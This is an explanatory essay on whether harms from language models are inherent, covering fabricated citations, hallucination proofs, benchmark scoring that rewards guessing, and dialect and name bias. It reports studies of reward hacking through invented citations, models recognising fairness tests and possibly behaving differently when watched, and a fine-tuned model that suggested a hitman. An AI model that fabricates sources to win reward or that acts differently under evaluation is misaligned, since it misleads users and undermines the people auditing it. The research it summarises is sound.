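The two causes together raise the rate by 55 points. If we add the training first, it contributes 5 points and the prompt then contributes 50. If we add the prompt first, it contributes nothing and the training contributes all 55. Neither order is the correct one. A common compromise, known in game theory as the Shapley value, averages the orders:

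$$\text{training} = \frac{5+55}{2} = 30, \qquad \text{prompt} = \frac{50+0}{2} = 25$$

The averages add up to the total harm of 55 points, but each is lower than the harm its repair would prevent. Deleting the prompt would prevent 50 points (its average is 25), and undoing the training would prevent 55 (its average is 30). These two figures add up to 105, almost twice the total harm, because the harm that requires both the prompt and the training is counted in each.

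The effect of one cause also depends on how common the other is. A risk factor for disease, for example, may have no effect until other conditions are present. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call such conditions component causes and explain that the strength of each depends on the prevalence of the others. In the invented example, if a share *q* of products use the prompt, the training adds 5 + 50*q* points on average. That is 10 points when a tenth of products use it and 50 points when nine tenths do, even though the training is the same.

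Lewontin mainly criticized analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides up the differences within a population rather than a single outcome. He showed that its results apply only to the population studied. If every product used the prompt, the rate of harm would be 5% without the training and 60% with it, so all the variation would come from training. If every model had the training, the rate would be 10% without the prompt and 60% with it, so all the variation would come from the prompt. Lewontin also warned against using such figures to decide what people can change, because even a trait whose variation is entirely genetic in some population might disappear after a simple change in the environment. The philosopher Northcott, who extended the critique more than thirty years later, also argues that the method is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

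Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that simply add. If a prompt raises the rate by the same amount whatever the training, the shares do not depend on the order or the population. Researchers can test whether the effects add by measuring the rate in all four cells of the table.

### A preregistered study of fabricated citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) fills in such a table with real models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A judge who likes answers with sources but never checks the sources would reward invented ones, so training on that judge's choices could teach a model to invent sources. Naboulsi published his hypotheses and analysis methods before he queried any model, which makes it harder to pick a favourable interpretation afterwards.

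He wrote 900 questions on American federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but seldom-cited works, and a third had no correct citation, so any source a model offered would be false. Twelve models with public weights answered every question. They came from three families, each tested as a base model and after three later stages of training. Each question came in four versions, including a plain one and one that asked for at least two citations. Software looked up the citations in public databases, and a language model with web search checked the ones the databases did not confirm.

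| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Plain question | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Models with later training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations lowered fabrication in base models and raised it sharply in models with later training. The difference between these two changes, 47.8 points, is the interaction. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. Averaging over the two orders in which later training and the request can be added would attribute 49 points to later training and 16 to the request, but the 16 points would not show that the request lowered fabrication in base models.

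The plain-question column shows that training had a large effect even without the request. When Naboulsi pooled all four versions of the questions, the estimated rate for seldom-cited works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final models. Most of the increase appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage added almost nothing after preference optimization.

But the results did not match the prediction that would have tied the increase most closely to reward hacking. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on seldom-cited works, where a model is unlikely to recall a real source and inventing one would be most rewarded. It rose about as steeply on well-known works. With twelve models, he had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted. He added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and still did not find the predicted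 pattern.

The base models are also an awkward comparison because they seldom cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so the base models' low rates partly reflect a failure to follow the request. One of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like an assistant, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the question asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why. With all fifteen models included, the interaction fell to 41.5 points, which is still large.

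The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations he used to check the automatic judge, and nobody repeated his work. In the larger of his two checks, about one in five citations that the system flagged as fabricated were real by his labels.

Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Models with later training might be better at following instructions, and a model that follows "cite your sources" without being able to look anything up will invent some. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, so he could not separate this explanation from reward hacking, or from the statistical theory that training favours confident guesses. He did show that a crude preference model would encourage the behaviour. He trained one on surface features of citations, with no information about whether they were real, and it chose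 the trained assistant's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. The preference almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference model was rewarding quantity.

The table is useful to someone who runs a product, whichever explanation is right. A company can expect more invented references if it adds "always cite sources" to the system prompt of such a model without connecting the model to a search tool or checking what it cites.

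### Cause and responsibility

Tracing a harm to training does not shift the blame away from the company, because its staff chose the objective, selected the data, decided how much weight to give users' clicks and approved the release. Yang and colleagues object to the usual account of sycophancy partly because it points to users' preferences and draws attention away from developers' decisions, even though developers tend to gain from the extra engagement while users bear most of the risk.

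The same is true of harms that a developer did not intend or know about. A landlord who never checks the smoke alarm is responsible for the missing warning even though he did not start the fire. OpenAI made a similar omission when it did not test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update. Its responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm and how hard the harm would have been to prevent.

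Responsibility also does not follow the shares in the invented example. Suppose one company trained the model and another wrote the prompt. The second can say that its prompt is harmless with other models, and the first can say that its model rarely does harm without the prompt. Both are right, and neither the 30 points nor the 25 determines who is responsible. If the first company knew about the combination and did not warn its customers, most of the blame may belong to it. If it did warn them and the second company still used the prompt, the blame shifts to the second company, even though the numbers in the table stay the same.

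Proof that a harm is inherent would not excuse anyone. Even if every working version of an assistant misled some people, its maker would still have decided to release it, to sell it for medical or financial advice, and whether to warn customers about the danger.

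## Confident falsehoods: what the mathematics forces and what scoring rewards

Hallucination has the strongest case for being inherent of the disputed harms, because people who call it inevitable can cite mathematical proofs. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

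*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two sources. Pretraining produces base models that are bound to make some of these errors, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, develops both points and adds an experiment.

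### Why a base model makes things up

The proof starts from a task that seems easier than writing, which is judging whether a text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training corpus contains only valid ones. Then set a test in which half the texts come from the corpus, half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which judges badly must also write badly, unless it is poorly calibrated:

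$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model's output is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from comparing the test with the model's output. Each error the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. Rejected valid texts also imply errors in the model's output. Suppose the model gives probabilities below the threshold to texts that make up 30% of the corpus. These texts make up 15% of the test, and the judge misclassifies all of them. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output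 also falls below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total output, because there are at most |*V*| of them and none has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The rest of that 30% consists of errors.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The theorem needs much less than this, only a small gap, δ, between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the corpus that does. Pretraining tends to close this gap. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would lower its cross-entropy, so training that minimizes cross-entropy should make that adjustment.

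Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose that a corpus contains no trace of certain people's birthdays and that the model can't answer "I don't know". A calibrated model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date because 1/365 is below it. It therefore wrongly rejects the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

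A real corpus mentions some birthdays often, such as Einstein's, and others only once, perhaps in an obituary. In the example that Kalai and colleagues use, 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, so they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing devised this way of using the facts that appear once to estimate how many others are missing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird is a species new to her is about a fifth.

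The exact version of this result subtracts further terms that shrink as the corpus grows. In the birthday example, it guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact for large corpora. They assume that the facts follow no pattern and that questions come up about as often as they did in training.

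These birthday errors depend on both the mathematical form of the objective and the training signal. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards calibration, and the corpus determines which facts are rare. If every birthday appeared many times in the corpus, this bound would not imply any errors. Base models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these do appear often. Removing false statements from the corpus would not help with the rare facts, because the bound holds even when the corpus contains no false statements.

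### Where the proof stops

The conclusion that every assistant must hallucinate needs four premises:

1. Some facts follow no pattern, and no corpus contains all of them. This is plainly true of birthdays.
2. Minimizing cross-entropy makes a model nearly calibrated. The argument about scaling supports this, and so do OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.
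3. A calibrated model that lacks such facts will state falsehoods about them. This follows from the theorem.
4. An assistant is calibrated in the same sense as its base model. Nothing guarantees this. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and a developer can train a model to answer "I don't know".

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose that 5% of the answers about birthdays in the corpus are "I don't know". The judge built from this model rejects every date, including the correct ones, so it gets 47.5% of the test wrong, and doubling that gives 95%. But the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, compared with 5% in the corpus, so δ is also 95%. Subtracting δ cancels the first 95%, and the bound falls to just below zero. Pretraining would never produce such a model, because it would be useless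 for predicting text.

A large δ therefore allows error-free answers but doesn't make them likely. A model could also lose its calibration by becoming more confident in its false answers.

Some hallucination is inherent in a base model fitted closely to a finite corpus. An assistant can avoid it if some version that holds back when unsure still works. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a system that never hallucinates, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which answers "I don't know" to everything else. But few people would accept it as a replacement for ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues summarize theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid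 ones. Whether a useful assistant can avoid hallucination depends on how much of that range users can do without.

To abstain, a model also needs some sign that its answer is likely to be wrong, and ignorance is not the only cause of errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues think a similar weakness may explain invented citations, since publications usually appear many times in a corpus.

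Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail even when they have the facts in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one out. When the scientists' names were the only options, eight model configurations chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37% of cases. Many of these errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. In a second test, on everyday choices such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so these rates don't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use. But requiring models to answer only when they have the facts would not have prevented these mistakes.

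### The argument from computability

Another proof that falsehoods are inevitable uses the theory of computation rather than calibration or corpora. Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates it. A language model is a computer program, so one can in principle list all possible models, and likewise all possible questions. One can then define the correct answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second question wrong, and so on down the lists.

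| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list, however long it is. Training a model further does not help, because the resulting model is also on the list.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any such list of models, there is some possible set of facts about which every model gets at least one answer wrong. The bottom row was constructed to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that the actual facts about birthdays, medicines or case law are such a set, or that every model hallucinates about the world. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, since the constructed truth is always yes or no. If a hallucination is a false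 statement presented as fact, a model that declined to answer question 1 would not have hallucinated.

Mohsin and colleagues also give an example based on an existing problem, rather than on correct answers constructed to suit the argument. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem.

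The argument again depends on the words "must answer". A cautious system could run each program for a million steps, answer "it stops" if the program stops by then, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave infinitely many questions open but never state a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a system could refuse to answer, but object that refusing reveals incompleteness. Refusing does make a system less useful, but people routinely accept it from human experts.

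"Infinitely many" also need not mean "often". Infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a trillion, but people rarely see one when shopping. Mohsin and colleagues reply that users do ask whether a piece of code will terminate. But programmers can prove the answer to many such questions, because the halting problem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. The theorem does rule out any promise of correct answers to every possible question, but an error rate that is never zero doesn't by itself mean the problem cannot be fixed.

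### Why guessing survives later training

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, yet released assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the best strategy is to guess every time. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its marking guide could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained factual errors.

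OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

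One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, a guess earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and the model does better by abstaining. The table gives the average score of a guess under four penalties.

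| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The stakes differ between questions, and a model cannot take them into account unless they are specified. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little damage, while a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry may kill someone.

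Such a statement can greatly change a model's behaviour. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions alone, it held back on most of them, answering 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When they added that only correct answers earned credit and invited a best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. A company that puts a similar line in a system prompt could undo much of the restraint produced by training.

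However, stating a penalty did not make models careful enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

The experiment changed the instructions and the marking but not the models' training, so it supports the claim that accuracy tests favour guessing but does not measure how much of today's guessing they caused. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Three of the four authors work or worked there, and an explanation based on the whole field's benchmarks places less responsibility on any one company. The arithmetic is sound regardless of who employs them, but a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own release tests without waiting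 for public leaderboards to change.

### What it costs to abstain

The February 2026 experiment also offers some of the best evidence on how much usefulness an assistant loses by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The published scores let readers calculate the share of wrong answers with and without this check.

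| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers and thirty fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favorable ratio, with ten fewer right answers and nineteen fewer wrong ones. The check was worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone asking about a drug dose would surely accept that trade-off, but someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz might not.

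The check was crude and needed three runs of the model for each question, so abstaining could have smaller drawbacks than these figures show. The figures also leave out how users react. A person who gets "I don't know" to a third of her questions may look the answers up or switch to an assistant that always answers.

### How often current assistants guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes false answers. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it, the test had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised version from October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as

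$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is thus the share of questions that a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right, so a model with a rate of 50% may still be right most of the time.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
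| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The Astra figure comes from "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the Opus figure comes from "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1" (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

The company's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Opus about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus's additional right answers made it more useful to someone who can check them, but Carbon was safer for anyone who can't because it gave fewer wrong ones.

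Argon's rate is lower still, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three and so was at most 46. That means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It may be able to answer fewer questions than Carbon, or it may decline some that it would have answered correctly. A low rate can mean little more than that a model often refuses to answer. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

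The models in the table were not all tested under the same conditions, because the Gemini models ran at a lower reasoning effort. The October revision also removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November do not show that the newer model guesses more. Companies' own figures can measure something different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it announced the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model.

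Different effort settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4% and 59%. Benchmark pressure cannot explain it either, since these developers all compete on much the same benchmarks. Their own training choices must account for a good part of it. Developers also do not always have to give up right answers to reduce guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported in its first results, in late 2025, that GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis found that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cut the rate from 92% to 51% at the same effort setting, while accuracy rose by four points.

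## Prejudice absorbed from text

Base models pick up prejudice because the corpus repeats the same prejudiced patterns many times, whereas they invent birthdays because it contains too little about them. The linguist Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is therefore an inevitable result of these models' current design. He compares trying to remove it to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

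Resnik calls a bias harmful, roughly, when a system's output depends on information that it would be wrong to use, such as an applicant's gender. One can measure this by comparing the probabilities of each output *o* with and without that information:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(o \mid \text{all information})\,\|\,P(o \mid \text{permitted information})\big)$$

The result is zero if removing the information changes nothing. (Resnik's formula is the inverse of this quantity, apparently by mistake, since it would give the worst score to a system that ignores gender completely.) Researchers test for the same kind of dependence by changing only the name on a résumé and checking whether the model's answer changes.

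### Three true statements about nurses

Resnik's argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining rewards fidelity to human text.
2. Human text reflects people's prejudices as well as their grammar and knowledge.
3. The objective cannot tell a definition from an accidental regularity, or an acceptable inference from an unacceptable one.
4. Later training changes a model's behaviour without removing what it learned in pretraining.

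He illustrates the third premise with three statements that are true in the United States today. The first is that a nurse is a healthcare worker, which is true by definition. The second is that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work. This could have been otherwise, but a visitor who uses it to find a nurse wrongs nobody. The third is that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. This is just as true, but a party guest who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is stereotyping her.

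Minimizing cross-entropy pushes a model to learn all three as patterns. Suppose that 85% of the pronouns for nurses in a corpus are "she" and the rest are "he". A model that predicts these proportions has an average loss of 0.42 per pronoun, while one that gives each pronoun an equal chance has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves the model towards 85%, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

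The first two premises are hard to dispute. Some readers told Resnik he was stating the obvious, since nobody writes from a neutral standpoint. The other two premises need more support.

### What a model can learn from a blind objective

Models learn grammar because it helps them predict text, even though cross-entropy has no term for grammar either. People also write a great deal about prejudice, including complaints, lawsuits and explanations of why a remark was offensive. To predict such writing well, a model needs some representation of which inferences people object to. The third premise is therefore true of the objective, but it does not imply that the trained model cannot represent the difference.

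Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction, and that a model can describe it when asked. He does not accept such answers as evidence, because a model can give the right explanation and still rely on the wrong pattern. *Could you be wrong* (2025) recounts an example from Bai and colleagues, who found that models which pass explicit tests of bias still make stereotyped pairings when asked to match names such as John and Sara with words such as "professional" and "kitchen". When asked how its pairings might be wrong, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias, so it could draw the distinction but had not used it when making the pairings.

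Evidence from inside the models avoids Resnik's objection. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the usual method of training a simple classifier to tell biased sentences from neutral ones using only a model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the model represents the difference in a form that a simple classifier can detect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarizes a related study in which Himelstein and colleagues examined ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Strongly biased preferences showed up as a separate pattern of internal activity before the models produced any output.

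A model that represents the difference may still act on the unacceptable inference, and pretraining does not discourage this if the inference improves the model's predictions. This is enough for Resnik to show a tendency towards prejudice, but it does not show that later training cannot correct it, because that training may be able to use the distinction the model already represents.

### Whether cleaner text would help

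Resnik acknowledges that his argument assumes pretraining on a huge, unselected sample of human text, and that selected material might produce less bias. His conclusion therefore does not cover models whose developers select the training text.

But deleting hateful sentences would not be enough. Accurate and polite sentences would still mostly refer to nurses as "she", because most nurses are women. To make a model give "he" and "she" equal odds, developers would have to change the proportions, for example by adding a copy of each sentence about a nurse with the pronoun swapped. Training with the same cross-entropy objective would then push the model towards 50% for each pronoun. This works only for patterns that developers have thought to look for, and Resnik points out that prejudices are too numerous to list and keep changing. During the Great Depression, for instance, people looked down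 on those who wore glasses.

A filter meant to protect a group may also delete much of what its members wrote. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters disproportionately remove writing in African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

Resnik would prefer to change the design so that a system separates a word's stable meaning from what people merely associate with it. The meaning of "nurse", for example, does not include gender. He accepts that such models might be less useful for a while, but argues that putting usefulness and market share first was a choice.

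### Overt and covert prejudice

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence for the fourth premise. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. These prompts never mentioned race. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only negative adjectives, such as "lazy", when dialect was the only cue, but only positive ones, such as "brilliant", when asked about African Americans directly.

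Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

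Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. Training raised the favourability of the overt adjectives, those the model produced about African Americans, from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The favourability of the covert adjectives, which it used to judge people who wrote like African Americans, went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

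This result fits the fourth premise, but it has a narrower explanation. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The comparison shows what happens when such examples are missing, and leaves open whether preference optimization could teach equal treatment if they were included.

Newer models still have the problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in the two dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Every model judged the writer hireable less often when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, he changed only the name in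 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but 18 rated them as less self-disciplined.

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors can most easily see, which is a lower score for a Black name on a job application, but have left less visible biases alone. That is plausible, but he did not compare models before and after the correction. He also tested only two varieties of English, so some of the dialect gap could be a penalty for informal writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues had checked for this using Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that it could not explain their results.

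Other studies have found much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji took 260 sentences in African American English and their standard American equivalents from an existing collection, and added versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely ten open-weight models were to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative adjectives more likely, while standard Nigerian English made them less likely. But the effects were modestly larger than those of a trivial change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

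Training against covert prejudice can reduce it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in scores shrank for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but it did not shrink consistently when the model compared two side by side. The fourth premise therefore describes common practice well, but nobody has shown that it always holds.

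Resnik doubts that tests of outputs could ever settle the matter, because a prejudice that disappears from one test may survive in another form. He would also want to understand the mechanism, as doctors do when they decide which side effects of a new cancer treatment to look for. He cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code, and one of the models then advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. The result supports his point that nobody can predict the effects of later training. It also shows that those effects can reach far beyond the training examples, which makes it harder to treat what a model learns in pretraining as fixed.

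### When an association reaches a decision

An association harms nobody unless it affects an output, but it remains a risk because a new prompt might bring it out. Two recent studies measured associations and decisions in the same models and found that the associations predicted the decisions poorly.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with common Chilean surnames and surnames typical of the country's elite. For each surname, the models divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. Seven models gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 62 more. The models then scored applicants who differed only in surname for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, including Gemini, the surname changed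 scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. The correlation between a model's association of surnames with status and the surname's effect on its scores was 0.20, though eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to invent names for people in various occupations. At most 0.24% of the orthopaedic surgeons were women, compared with more than 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. But when the same models scored résumés against a job description, three of them showed no significant differences in scores between names associated with different ethnic groups and genders. This is probably because a résumé gives the model evidence about the applicant, while a model asked to invent a surgeon has little to go on except the stereotype.

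Resnik found hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, but argues that signs of danger in a test tube are enough to delay a drug. The comparison justifies testing before release, though laboratory results about associations cannot show how many people lose a job or a flat.

A model can also retain a signal about race without that signal affecting its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes taking the difference between a model's internal representations of Black and white applicants, adding it to cases the model had approved, and counting how many approvals became denials. The difference grew from layer to layer, but decisions were sensitive to this change only in the middle layers.

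Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for name bias. Across 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models might have behaved well because they often recognized the test. When candidates differed only in their names, the models volunteered that the request was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In disguised versions, with candidates of varying quality, the models did so only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant penalty. Hiring was the only area where they could rule out a penalty of the size reported in earlier work. They also warn that their conclusions may not apply when dialect, rather than a name, signals a person's race.

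### A poem and a hiring tool

If a user asks for a poem about a nurse and the assistant writes "she", the user loses little and can ask for another version. If millions of stories and textbook examples contain no female surgeons, the harm may be larger, but it is spread over many readers and hard to measure. In a hiring tool, the same kind of association could keep one applicant from getting a job, and she would probably never learn why.

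An employer's choices determine how much a model's bias affects job applicants. Roy and colleagues found that one model they tested, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both scores would earn an interview if the employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 70, but only the 85 would if the cutoff were 80.

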